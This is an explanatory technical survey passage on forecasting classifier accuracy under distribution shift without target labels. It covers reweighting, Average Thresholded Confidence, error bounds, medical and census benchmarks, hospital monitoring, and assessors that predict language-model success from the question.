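It follows that no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift (Corollary 1). Garg and colleagues give an example where the shift could be either covariate shift or label shift, and they state that the two assumptions give different errors for every classifier. That claim is too strong, because their derivation contains a sign error. For example, if the classifier above were right on 80 percent of both A and B in the source data, both assumptions would give an accuracy of 80 percent. The corollary still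 holds, because it needs only one case where the two assumptions give different accuracies.

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) proves that learning algorithms need some assumption about the target labels even if they test the target inputs first. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) recommends stating the assumed kind of shift before using a method that uses no labels, and labelling a sample of the target data if nothing justifies the assumption.

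### When the right answers change

Concept shift can leave the inputs unchanged. The binning predictor described earlier used past agreement in each confidence band to forecast 81 percent agreement for a batch of 1,000 cases. Suppose agreement in the middle band, which has 400 of the new cases, falls from 80 to 60 percent. The model then matches people on 380 + 240 + 110 = 730 cases, or 73 percent, but the forecast stays at 81 percent.

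The predictor cannot detect the fall in accuracy, because the base model's confidence depends only on the input. When the Bureau of Labor Statistics changed its injury codes, a model trained on the old codes would have kept assigning the old code for a fracture with the same confidence as before.

### Reweighting by inputs

The reweighting described earlier gives the correct accuracy under covariate shift. In the example, each A in the source data gets a weight of 0.7/0.5, or 1.4, and each B a weight of 0.6, so the weighted accuracy is 87 percent.

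When inputs have too many features to count each kind, engineers can train a *domain classifier* to distinguish source inputs from target inputs. If $q(x)$ is its estimated probability that input $x$ comes from the target data, and there are $n_S$ source and $n_T$ target inputs, the weight is

$$w(x)=\frac{n_S}{n_T}\cdot\frac{q(x)}{1-q(x)}$$

With 1,000 inputs from each side, 500 source inputs and 700 target inputs are of kind A. So $q$ is 700/1,200 for A, and the weight is again 1.4.

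Białek, Kuberski and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, use the same weights to recalibrate the base model's confidence. They fit the calibration on weighted source data, apply it to the target inputs and average the results. In their tests on US census data, this estimate was slightly more accurate than weighting the source accuracy directly. The method also assumes covariate shift, so they warn that it fails under concept shift.

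Both methods fail when target inputs lie outside the range of the source data. Suppose the new batch is 50 percent A, 30 percent B and 20 percent C, and C never occurred in the source data. Reweighting the source inputs can't show how the classifier will do on C. A and B contribute 0.5 × 90 + 0.3 × 80, or 69 points of accuracy, so overall accuracy could be anywhere from 69 percent, if the classifier gets every C wrong, to 89 percent, if it gets every C right. If engineers rescale the weights of A and B to add up to one, they get 86 percent, but this assumes that the classifier does as well on C as on the rest. For the injury coder, the covid reports of 2020 were this kind of new input.

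Kinds of input that are present but rare in the source data also make the accuracy estimate less precise. If C made up 10 of 1,000 source inputs and 20 percent of the target data, each of the ten would count 20 times. If accuracy on C were 80 percent, the standard error from those ten records would be 12.6 percentage points for C alone and 2.5 points for the whole batch.

### Reweighting by labels

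In the example, label 1 rises from 55 to 83.3 percent of inputs under label shift, so each source input with label 1 gets a weight of 1.51 and each with label 0 gets 0.37. The weighted accuracy is 83 percent.

Garg and colleagues list two conditions for this correction. Every label in the target data must also occur in the source data, and the inputs that belong to different labels must be distinguishable. If a model flagged half of the head scans with bleeding and half of those without, it would flag 50 percent of scans in every department, however common bleeding was there. If it instead flagged 55 percent of scans with bleeding and 45 percent of those without, an error of one percentage point in the share flagged would become an error of ten points in the estimated share with bleeding.

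Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, tested corrections on a system that sorts users' requests by purpose and accepts only answers with high confidence. They aimed for 90 percent accuracy on the accepted answers, but accuracy fell to 75.3 percent when requests outside the system's scope rose to 30 percent of the total. Reweighting with the exact label frequencies raised it to 93.5 percent, but coverage was only 45.5 percent.

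They also changed the right answers without changing the inputs. Weights based on the inputs were useless here, because the mix of inputs had stayed the same. With fresh labels, they could restore 91.3 percent accuracy after a mild shift, but coverage fell by about half. After a shift twice as severe, the recalibrated system accepted no answers.

### Letting labels and features shift together

Some methods allow both the labels and the inputs to change, as long as something else stays fixed. In the A and B example, suppose that inputs are also either long or short. Among both A and B, 80 percent of inputs with label 1 are long, compared with 30 percent of those with label 0, and the shift doesn't change this. Under covariate shift, 20 percent of the new B inputs have label 1, so 40 percent of them should be long. Under label shift, about half have label 1, so about 55 percent should be long.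 Engineers can tell which shift occurred by counting the long B inputs, which doesn't require any labels.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, call this *sparse joint shift*. The labels and up to $m$ features may change in any way, but the other features must keep the same distribution once the label and the shifted features are known. If $I$ is the set of shifted features and $I^c$ the rest, the assumption is

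$$p_S(x_{I^c}\mid x_I,y)=p_T(x_{I^c}\mid x_I,y)$$

Label shift is the special case where no feature shifts separately. Covariate shift is also a special case if it starts from only a few features. Chen, Zaharia and Zou give the example of a company whose customers start leaving more often in some states and less often in others, while the customers who leave in each state look the same as before.

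Their method searches for weights that make the source inputs match the target inputs and that depend only on the label and a few features. It then calculates the weighted accuracy. They proved that the unlabelled inputs determine the answer if the stable features can distinguish the labels. Since engineers may not know which features shifted, this condition has to hold for every candidate set, which is impossible if more than half of the features can shift. *Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification* (2023) identifies inconsistencies in the algorithms that could prevent them from finding the best weights.

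In *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, Steinhardt and Liang (2016) instead estimate error by assuming only that certain features are conditionally independent in both the source and target data. Two features are conditionally independent if, once the label is known, one gives no further information about the other. The best answer for a given input can change, so the method can handle some concept shifts.

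### When Average Thresholded Confidence is exact

ATC forecasts accuracy as the share of inputs on which the system's confidence is above a threshold. The assumption behind it is harder to state. Garg and colleagues studied an artificial problem in which the forecast is exact. Each input has a reliable feature, which determines the label, and a *spurious feature*, which usually matches the label but doesn't determine it. The background of an animal photograph is a typical spurious feature.

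Suppose the reliable feature is spread evenly between 1 and 9 for label 1 and between −9 and −1 for label 0. The spurious feature is +1 or −1, and it matches the sign of the reliable feature in 80 percent of source inputs. A classifier adds the reliable feature to three times the spurious feature and predicts label 1 if the sum is positive. Its confidence rises with the sum's distance from zero.

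When the features match, the sum is at least 4 from zero and the answer is always right. When they conflict, the spurious feature moves the sum 3 units in the wrong direction, so the classifier is wrong if the reliable feature's size is below 3. It is therefore wrong on a quarter of the conflicting inputs, or 5 percent of the source data.

ATC sets its threshold so that 5 percent of source inputs fall below it. Here the threshold is a distance of 1 from zero, or a confidence of 0.73. The inputs below it are the conflicting ones whose reliable feature has a size between 2 and 4. ATC counts all of these as errors, although the classifier is right when the size is between 3 and 4. It also misses the errors where the size is between 1 and 2, and these two mistakes cancel.

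They still cancel if the features conflict more often in the target data. But Garg and colleagues point out that ATC can overestimate accuracy if the range of the reliable feature shrinks.

| Conflicting inputs | Size of reliable feature | True accuracy | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (source) | 1 to 9 | 95% | 95% |
| 60% | 1 to 9 | 85% | 85% |
| 60% | 1 to 5 | 70% | 70% |
| 60% | 1 to 3 | 40% | 70% |

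In this example, shrinking the range is harmless until its upper end falls below 4. In the last row, the classifier is wrong on every conflicting input. ATC misses half of these errors because no right answers remain below the threshold to balance them. Engineers can't check this balance on real target data without labels.

### Bounds on the error

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, calculate an upper limit on the target error instead of a single estimate. They train a second classifier $h'$, the *critic*, to agree with the original classifier $h$ as much as possible on the source data and disagree with it as much as possible on the target data. The *disagreement discrepancy* $\Delta(h,h')$ is their disagreement rate on target inputs minus their disagreement rate on source inputs.

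The true labels $y^*$ also have a discrepancy with the classifier, which is exactly the rise in its error from source to target. Rosenfeld and Garg assume that this is no larger than the critic's, $\Delta(h,y^*)\le\Delta(h,h')$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{error}_T(h)\le\text{error}_S(h)+\Delta(h,h')+\sqrt{\frac{(n_S+4n_T)\log(1/\delta)}{2\,n_S n_T}}$$

where the first two terms on the right are measured on samples. The square root allows for chance variation. With 5,000 inputs on each side and $\delta=0.01$, it is 4.8 points.

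In the A and B example, the best critic disagrees with the classifier on every A and agrees on every B, so it disagrees on 70 percent of target inputs and 50 percent of source inputs. Leaving chance aside, the target error is at most the source error of 15 percent plus this 20-point difference, or 35 percent, so the target accuracy is at least 65 percent. This bound holds under both covariate shift and label shift. It would fail if a concept shift cut accuracy on A to 50 percent, because overall accuracy would then be 59 percent.

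Rosenfeld and Garg argue that their assumption is reasonable because they train the critic to find the classifier's failures, whereas nobody chooses the true labels to make the classifier fail. In tests on 11 image collections, the limit held for 98.9 percent of shifts when the critic used the classifier's output scores. ATC, which is not designed to avoid overestimates, gave a forecast no higher than the true accuracy for 30 percent. Avoiding overestimates made the limit less precise, with an average distance of 15.0 points from the true accuracy, compared with 6.7 for ATC.

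These figures exclude classifiers with *domain-adversarial* training, which penalises a network if its internal features reveal whether an input comes from the source or target data. A critic with a large discrepancy would also reveal this, so the training keeps the discrepancy small even if the true error is large. For these classifiers, the limit held for only 75 percent of shifts.

Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, tighten the limit by no longer rewarding the critic for disagreeing with the classifier on inputs that are common in both the source and target data. The critic would otherwise have to agree and disagree with the classifier at once on these inputs, which can make the limit too pessimistic. They assume instead that the classifier's errors on the shared inputs contribute no more to its target error than to its source error.

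This is a stronger assumption. In the example, all inputs are shared, so the limit on error would be the source error of 15 percent. That limit holds under covariate shift, where the target error is 13 percent, but not under label shift, where it is 17 percent. Mishra and Liu also show that if the correct labelling differs between source and target, the limit needs an extra term, which is the lowest combined error that any single classifier could achieve on both. Calculating this term requires target labels, so in practice they assume it is zero.

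Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, use a performance predictor to test whether accuracy on a new batch has fallen by more than a tolerated margin $m$. Their predictor is a logistic regression on 12 features of the base model's outputs. They can limit the risk of wrongly approving a model, but only if they know how far the predictor overestimates accuracy on the source data, $\delta_S$, and on the target data, $\delta_T$. They then replace the margin with

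$$m'=m+\delta_S-\delta_T$$

In the concept-shift example, past agreement was 86.5 percent and the forecast was 81 percent, a predicted fall of 5.5 points. With a margin of 10 points, the model would pass if the batch was large enough, although agreement has actually fallen by 13.5 points. The predictor overestimates agreement on the target data by 8 points. Subtracting this error from the margin leaves 2 points, which is less than the predicted fall, so the model doesn't pass.

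Pouget and colleagues left the margin uncorrected in their own tests and still got good results on satellite images. In about 8,400 trials where accuracy had fallen by more than 3 points, their test never approved the model. The guarantee doesn't cover those trials, because it requires a value for $\delta_T$. Pouget and colleagues recommend periodically labelling a small sample of the new data to estimate that value.

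## How large are the errors on shifted data?

Researchers measure an estimator's error by forecasting accuracy with the target labels hidden, then comparing the forecast with the true accuracy calculated from those labels. The errors range from less than 1 percentage point to more than 40, depending on how the data changed, the classifier and the performance measure being forecast.

### The 2022 test bed

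Garg and colleagues tested Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC) and competing methods on 13 datasets of images and text. Some shifts were artificial, such as blur or noise added to photographs. Others came from new data, including sketches of the same objects, satellite images from later years, product reviews by new reviewers and online comments that mention particular demographic groups.

The table gives the estimation error in points, averaged over four training runs. The researchers first recalibrated each classifier on source data with temperature scaling. ATC here uses entropy instead of the highest probability.

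| Data and shift | Average confidence | Difference of confidences (DoC) | Binning predictor | Disagreement of two copies | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, new photographs and sketches | 6.02 | 5.76 | 6.50 | 6.23 | 0.80 |
| ImageNet, artificial damage | 8.51 | 7.90 | 10.12 | 6.32 | 4.89 |
| Satellite images, later years | 12.84 | 4.45 | 4.31 | 5.74 | 2.72 |
| Amazon reviews, new reviewers | 2.38 | 2.28 | 2.29 | 17.87 | 1.59 |
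| Toxic comments, by group mentioned | 11.03 | 10.99 | 10.80 | 16.65 | 7.14 |
| Nonliving-26, known subpopulations | 16.14 | 15.58 | 17.17 | 16.63 | 10.26 |
| Nonliving-26, new subpopulations | 29.87 | 29.31 | 31.53 | 29.56 | 18.26 |

ATC had the smallest error in every row, but its error depended on the confidence score used. Using the highest probability instead of entropy lowered the error on damaged ImageNet photographs from 4.89 points to 2.53, but raised it on the new subpopulations of Nonliving-26 from 18.26 to 20.12. Engineers without target labels can't tell which version will do better.

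Without recalibration by temperature scaling, average confidence had an error of 18.13 points on the new ImageNet photographs and sketches, three times its error with scaling. Even with scaling, its error on the satellite images had a standard deviation of 12 points between training runs, so a forecast could be good or useless depending on the run.

Disagreement between two copies of a model predicted performance poorly on text. The copies shared many mistakes, perhaps because both started from the same pretrained language model.

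### New subpopulations

Nonliving-26 is one of the four BREEDS datasets, which merge ImageNet's classes into broader ones. A class such as "bird", for example, might contain finches and owls in training but only parrots in the new batch. Both Nonliving-26 rows include artificially damaged photographs, so the new subpopulations account for the difference between them. Across the four datasets, ATC's error on new subpopulations ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points, and the other methods' from 20.6 to 31.5.

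Errors this large can arise even when confidence falls. Suppose a classifier gives high confidence to 70 percent of a new batch and low confidence to the rest. On the source data, it was right on 95 percent of high-confidence inputs and 50 percent of low-confidence ones, so the binning predictor forecasts an accuracy of 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 50, or 81.5 percent. But if the classifier is right on only 60 percent of high-confidence inputs and 25 percent of low-confidence ones from the new subpopulations, its true accuracy is 49.5 percent. The forecast is 32 points too high because it accounts for the new mix of confidence levels but not for the lower accuracy at each level.

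ATC and DoC also take the relationship between confidence and accuracy from the source data. Disagreement doesn't use confidence, but two copies trained on the same finches and owls can give a parrot the same wrong label. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) describes an estimator that fuses two models' predictions to replace the missing labels. A second model that had learned about parrots could expose some of the first model's errors. But the estimator still sets its threshold on source data, so its forecast depends on that threshold remaining suitable for the shifted data.

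### Fitting a line to known shifts

An organisation with labelled batches from earlier shifts can fit a line that predicts the fall in accuracy from the fall in confidence. Garg and colleagues tried this with DoC on the BREEDS datasets, fitting the line on shifted images of known subpopulations and applying it to new subpopulations.

On Living-17, a dataset of animals, fitting reduced DoC's error from 24.41 points to 13.26. ATC, which used no fitting and no labels from shifted data, had an error of 10.22. The relationship between confidence and accuracy differed for the new subpopulations, so a line fitted to the known ones gave poor forecasts. On Nonliving-26, however, the fitted line had a slightly lower error than the version of ATC that uses the highest probability (18.13 points against 19.37).

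Lines can transfer better when the new batch contains the same kinds of object. In a 2025 benchmark, Deng and colleagues fitted lines to artificially damaged images and tested them on real ones, such as sketches, paintings and photographs from other sources. The accuracies on the real images were close to the line for the nuclear norm, which combines confidence with the spread of predictions over classes. ATC and DoC deviated more on sketches and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs designed to remove common biases. The benchmark did not deliberately introduce new subpopulations, so it doesn't contradict the BREEDS result.

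In the benchmark, confidence measures also worked much better for some networks than for others. On damaged ImageNet photographs, ATC's $R^2$ was 0.98 for a vision transformer but 0.41 for ConvNeXt, another common type of image network. The nuclear norm's $R^2$ was at least 0.96 for every network and dataset. On images with simulated three-dimensional effects, such as fog that thickens with distance, ATC's average $R^2$ was slightly higher than the nuclear norm's, at 0.985 against 0.975.

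Deng and colleagues used the same measures to rank many models on one unlabelled dataset, as an organisation might when choosing between suppliers. They scored each ranking by its rank correlation with the true one, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. ATC scored 0.99 on newly collected ImageNet photographs but 0.11 on Camelyon17, a collection of images of tissue that may contain tumours. The nuclear norm scored 0.94 on the photographs and 0.77 on Camelyon17. Good results on standard photographs are therefore weak evidence that an estimator will work on medical images.

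### Accuracy and precision on medical images

Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025), in *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, tested estimators on three public collections of chest X-rays. For each collection, they trained three classifiers, one each to detect fluid around the lungs, an enlarged heart and a collapsed lung. They tested each classifier on held-out images from its own collection and on images from the other two.

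They also extended ATC to measures beyond accuracy. They set one threshold for the source scans that a classifier flags, so that the share scoring above it equals the precision. They set another for the scans it clears, so that the share scoring above it equals the share that are truly healthy. They then applied both thresholds to new scans to estimate the number of right and wrong answers in each group, and calculated accuracy, precision, recall and F1 from these counts. For comparison, they also fitted ordinary ATC's single threshold directly to each measure.

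The table converts their average errors to percentage points.

| Measure | Average confidence, other collections | ATC with one threshold, other collections | ATC with two thresholds, other collections | ATC with two thresholds, own collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 6.4 | 6.4 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| Recall | 12.4 | 16.0 | 10.5 | 4.0 |
| Precision | 47.6 | 23.6 | 14.8 | 0.9 |
| F1 | 31.4 | 25.4 | 14.0 | 1.3 |

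With two thresholds, predictions for other collections were off by about five times as much for precision as for accuracy. Average confidence mispredicted precision by 47 points even on the classifier's own collection, so the shift caused little of that error. Most of it probably came from poor calibration, and temperature scaling did not consistently help.

Precision is harder to forecast partly because it depends strongly on how common the disease is. Suppose a classifier flags 80 percent of scans with a disease and 10 percent of scans without it. If 38 percent of scans have the disease, accuracy is 86 percent and precision is 83 percent. If only 5 percent have it, accuracy rises to about 90 percent but precision falls to 30 percent. An estimator that doesn't account for the change in prevalence might be only a few points off on accuracy and more than 50 points off on precision.

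Flühmann and colleagues tested changes in prevalence by resampling scans so that between 5 and 95 percent showed fluid around the lungs, compared with 38 percent originally. Every estimator did poorly. Using two thresholds worked better for precision and F1, which depend on prevalence. For recall and specificity, which don't, a single threshold fitted to the measure worked better. The researchers recommend testing separately for the type of shift alongside the estimator.

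### MOVAL and rare classes

*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) extends the use of a separate threshold for each class to any number of classes, in a tool called MOVAL. A classifier trained on data in which some classes are rare tends to be overconfident about the common classes and underconfident about the rare ones. A single correction can make average confidence equal overall accuracy while leaving both errors in place.

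MOVAL therefore fits a correction for each predicted class. For ATC, the threshold $t_j$ for class $j$ satisfies

$$\frac{1}{N_j}\sum_{i:\,f(x_i)=j}\mathbb 1\bigl[c(x_i)>t_j\bigr]=A_j$$

where $N_j$ is the number of source inputs that the classifier assigns to class $j$, and $A_j$ is its accuracy on them.

Suppose a classifier assigns 900 of 1,000 source inputs to a common class, with 95 percent accuracy, and the other 100 to a rare class, with 60 percent accuracy. Overall accuracy is 91.5 percent, or 85 errors, so a single threshold must leave 85 inputs below it. Because the classifier is underconfident about the rare class, 70 of those 85 inputs might be rare-class predictions.

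A new batch has 600 common-class and 400 rare-class predictions, with accuracy and confidence unchanged within each group. Its true accuracy is 81 percent. With the single threshold, 10 common-class and 280 rare-class predictions fall below it, so the forecast is 71 percent. With separate thresholds, 30 and 160 fall below, so the forecast is 81 percent, which is correct.

MOVAL can apply the same class-wise correction to temperature scaling and DoC. It can also measure confidence with entropy or one of two other scores instead of the highest probability. The full version, MOVAL Ensemble, averages the calibrated probabilities from three combinations of correction and confidence score.

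Li and colleagues trained a classifier on one collection of skin-lesion images and tested it on seven collections from other institutions.

| Method | Average error in estimated accuracy, points |
|---|---|
| Average confidence, uncorrected | 20.8 |
| DoC | 15.3 |
| ATC | 8.3 |
| ATC with a threshold for each class | 6.0 |
| MOVAL Ensemble | 3.9 |

The ensemble's advantage over simpler methods may be smaller than it appears in the table. Ordinary ATC with a different confidence score, called energy, had an error of 4.9 points, and a difference of one point could be chance with only seven collections. The researchers also combined different methods for different tasks and measures, and described the result as an ensemble of the best methods. If they chose those methods based on errors on the test data, users should expect larger errors on a new task.

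As with the chest X-rays, accuracy was much easier to forecast than precision. The ensemble's average error across the skin lesions and two artificially unbalanced versions of the CIFAR image collections was 3.1 points for accuracy, 14.8 for F1 and 24.1 for precision. The best existing method had errors of 4.9, 20.6 and 27.3. Li and colleagues advise treating the precision estimate as only a rough guide when the positive class is very rare or its frequency has changed.

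Class-wise correction did not eliminate the errors caused by label shift either. When a test batch contained only the two rarest classes of unbalanced CIFAR-10, the correction reduced the average error in estimated accuracy from 27.0 to 21.7 points.

The gains were larger in segmentation, where a model marks the outline of an organ or lesion on a scan. Most of each scan is background, so a single correction for all classes mainly reflects the background. On three-dimensional scans of the prostate and of brain lesions, class-wise correction reduced the average error in estimated F1 from 15.4 to 4.7 points.

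Li and colleagues designed MOVAL for changes in scanners, imaging protocols and sites. They assume that the labelling rules and the patient population stay the same. They recommend manual review if the four confidence scores give very different estimates, because the shift may then be more severe than a change of scanner.

### Census records from later years

Errors in estimated accuracy were smaller on census records than on medical images from other institutions. Białek and colleagues used US census records from all 50 states to predict outcomes such as income and employment. They trained models on 2015 records, fitted the estimators on 2016 records, and forecast performance for 2017 and 2018. The test covered 959 combinations of dataset and model, with 36,557 batches of 2,000 records. Because the test records came from later years, this is closer to real monitoring than a test on artificially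 damaged images.

The errors are given in *standard errors*, which measure how much performance varies by chance between batches of this size. For a model with 80 percent accuracy, one standard error is about 0.9 percentage points. If performance varied only by chance, a prediction of no change since 2016 would be off by about 0.8 standard errors on average.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
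| Assume no change since 2016 | 1.68 | 1.48 | 2.54 |
| ATC | 1.58 | 1.91 | 3.02 |
| DoC, with a fitted line | 1.18 | 1.39 | 2.58 |
| Average of recalibrated probabilities | 1.13 | 1.09 | 1.05 |
| Reweighted source performance | 1.05 | 1.07 | 1.06 |
| Reweighted recalibration | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

The last method, Probabilistic Adaptive Performance Estimation (PAPE), is the weighted recalibration described earlier. For a model with 80 percent accuracy, PAPE's average error would be about 0.9 points, compared with 1.5 points for assuming no change. Assuming no change was also accurate when true performance changed little, and PAPE's advantage was greatest when it changed a lot.

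In a separate test on records from California, every method was less accurate on smaller batches, and the method that reweights source performance lost the most accuracy. Three of the four researchers worked for NannyML, which makes monitoring software, so they had a commercial interest in the result.

These results reverse the ranking from the 2022 test bed. ATC was the best method there, but on the census records it forecast accuracy barely better than assuming no change, and it forecast AUROC and F1 worse than that assumption. This is partly because ATC was designed to forecast only accuracy, but the type of data probably matters too. Recalibrated probabilities on tabular records can stay nearly correct under a mild shift, and averaging them uses more information than counting how many exceed a threshold. Image classifiers are often badly overconfident on shifted images, so their average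 confidence predicts their accuracy poorly.

### Do the forecasts run too high?

When a model's performance drops, predictors usually forecast too small a drop. Flühmann and colleagues showed this by adding white bars to the sides of some chest X-rays. The presence of the bars matched the diagnosis in 80 percent of the training images, so the classifier learned to rely on them. They then made test batches in which the bars matched the diagnosis in anywhere from 0 to 100 percent of the images.

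The forecasts stayed too close to performance on the source data. As the share fell below 80 percent, the classifier's performance fell more than the forecasts did. When the share rose above 80 percent, the forecasts were too low. Underestimating a fall is the more dangerous error for organisations, which mostly worry about falls in performance.

Li and colleagues also found that forecasts based on uncorrected confidence consistently overestimated performance on every measure. ATC corrects for overconfidence on the source data, but it still overestimated accuracy on about 70 percent of the shifts in Rosenfeld and Garg's tests, described earlier.

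Deng and colleagues report the opposite on harder sets of real images, where measures other than the nuclear norm tended to underestimate accuracy. But these forecasts came from lines fitted to artificially damaged images. Such a line gives a forecast that is too low if the classifier is less confident on real images than on damaged ones it classifies equally well, and too high if it is more confident.

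### Checks in working hospitals

To test a forecast in a working hospital, staff have to record it, wait for reliable labels and compare the two. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that only 9 percent of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration included a plan for surveillance after deployment. According to Fang and colleagues, monitoring in radiology consists of comparing a product's past outputs with labels that radiologists add by hand.

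Radiologists already write a report for each scan, so these reports can provide labels at lower cost. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) describes a system that checks a commercial triage tool by having several open language models extract the diagnosis from the final reports. The researchers used several models because single models varied in performance. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review, describes a similar system that covers several healthcare facilities and lets local administrators inspect cases where the AI system's output differs from the report.

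According to the review, labels extracted in this way contain errors, which distort the comparison just as human mistakes do. If an imaging model is right on 90 percent of scans and the extracted yes-or-no labels are right on 95 percent, with independent errors, a perfect forecast would appear 4 points too high. This gap is larger than the best estimator's error on the chest X-rays.

Radiologists may also anchor on the AI system's output if they see it before writing their reports. Hospitals can avoid this by first running a new model without showing clinicians its results. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a hospital platform that requires this silent period. A hospital could make its forecasts during the period and compare them with reports that the model had not influenced. After the model goes live, the platform records whether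 clinicians agree with each output, stores any corrected labels, and monitors changes in the inputs. Hospitals can use these records to detect a later fall in performance, but the labels are no longer independent of the model.

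## Can success be forecast from the question alone?

An *assessor* uses only the question to estimate the probability that a particular model will answer it correctly. Most of the predictors described so far need the base model to process the input first. Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed introduced assessors in 2022.

A forecast made from the question alone lets an organisation refuse the question, pass it to a person or choose a different model. Suppose a cheap model has a 92 percent chance of answering one question correctly and a 40 percent chance on another, while an expensive model has a 95 percent chance on both. Using the expensive model only for the second question saves an expensive run and lowers the chance of a correct answer to the first by 3 percentage points. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 study in which small language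 models forecast the results of larger ones on certain tasks, which nearly halved both errors and computing costs. People forecast poorly without help, and in another experiment the paper cites, they barely beat chance at predicting GPT-4's performance.

When a failed run can do damage, the forecast has to come before the run. *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2025) gives the example of forecasting whether a self-driving car will complete a particular journey safely. Pacchiardi and colleagues add that a persuasive wrong answer can't mislead an assessor, because the assessor doesn't take the answer as input.

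The assessor also cannot use information from the answer or the model's confidence in it. If a model gets the same question right on some attempts and wrong on others, the assessor gives every attempt the same forecast. Suppose a model succeeds on 90 percent of attempts at easy questions and 50 percent at hard ones, with equal numbers of each. A perfect assessor forecasts 0.9 and 0.5, so its calibration is perfect, but its AUROC is only 0.74. A predictor that also reads the answers could do better by recognising some of the failed attempts.

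### Training on test results

Assessors learn from models' results on individual test questions. In Romero-Alvarado and colleagues' notation, each training row is $\langle x_i, m_s, l_{i,s}\rangle$, where $x_i$ describes question $i$, $m_s$ describes model $s$, and $l_{i,s}$ is the model's score on the question. An assessor for a single model doesn't need $m_s$. The rows don't include the assessed model's output or confidence.

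Developers already test their models on benchmarks with known answers, so much of the data on which questions each model gets right or wrong exists. But many developers publish only averages, and Pacchiardi and colleagues found it hard to get results for individual questions across a wide range of strong models.

Engineers also have to turn each question into numbers. One way is a *text embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. A classifier trained on embeddings can detect when a new question resembles ones the base model got wrong. Engineers can instead fine-tune a language model to read the question and output a probability of success. Both methods can rely on wording that predicts success in the training data but not elsewhere. Ratings of what a question demands, such as how much logical reasoning or knowledge of chemistry it requires, may predict success better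 on unfamiliar subjects.

### Rating a question's demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) compared all three kinds of input. The revised version in *Nature* (2026) has the same main results.

They rate each question from 0 to 5+ on 18 scales. Eleven scales cover abilities such as verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and modelling other people's minds. Five cover knowledge, from everyday facts to the natural sciences. The other two are *atypicality*, which measures how unlikely the question is to have appeared online or in textbooks, and *volume*, which rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need. As a rule of thumb, one person in $10^{l-1}$ can answer a question at level $l$, or one in 1,000 at level 4. A nineteenth number, *unguessability*, is the percentage chance that a guess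 will be wrong, which is 75 for a question with four options.

GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Five of the researchers rated a sample of 900 and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. Agreement between their consensus and GPT-4o's ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect and 0.7 usually counts as good.

The ratings help explain why a model can do well on one mathematics benchmark and badly on another. One of the 15 language models in the study, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, has estimated abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in forming abstractions. An ability of 4.5 means the model has an even chance of correctly answering a question at that level, provided the question's other demands are lower. A typical question from the school-mathematics benchmark GSM8K has levels of 2, 1 and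 0 on these scales, and the model answered 90.5 percent of GSM8K correctly. Questions in the hard version of OlymMATH, a collection of olympiad problems, have levels around 4 and sometimes 5, and the model answered 13.3 percent of them correctly.

The researchers fitted a separate *random forest* for each of the 15 models. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each fitted to a different random sample of the data. Each forest takes a question's 19 numbers and returns the probability that its model will succeed. The researchers compared these forests with a random forest that used averaged word embeddings and with a fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B that read the full question.

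They tested each assessor on held-out questions from tasks in its training data, on tasks outside that data, and on whole benchmarks outside it. The table shows the average results across the 15 models, with more weight given to the more accurate models.

| Test questions | Demand ratings, AUROC | ECE | Embeddings, AUROC | ECE | Fine-tuned LLaMA, AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.011 | 0.805 | 0.032 | 0.840 | 0.043 |
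| New tasks | 0.810 | 0.022 | 0.740 | 0.047 | 0.788 | 0.075 |
| New benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.037 | 0.480 | 0.114 | 0.692 | 0.121 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings separated right from wrong answers no better than the fine-tuned model did, but they had an advantage on unfamiliar questions. On new benchmarks, the ratings kept much of their ability to tell right from wrong answers, while embeddings did slightly worse than chance.

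The results behind these averages differ greatly between base models. For GPT-4o, the ratings had an AUROC of 0.826 on new benchmarks, against 0.740 for the fine-tuned model. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate model in the study, the figures were 0.710 and 0.704. Like today's leading models, o1 reasons at length before answering, so its results are probably the better guide to how assessors would do now. Zhou and colleagues suggest that their benchmarks contain too few very hard questions to challenge the strongest models, and that 63 tasks are too few to cover the possible combinations of demands well.

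Calibration was still much better with the ratings, even for o1, where they had an ECE of 0.015 on new benchmarks, compared with 0.095 for the fine-tuned model. Recalibrating the fine-tuned model might close some of this gap, although a correction fitted to old benchmarks may not hold on new ones.

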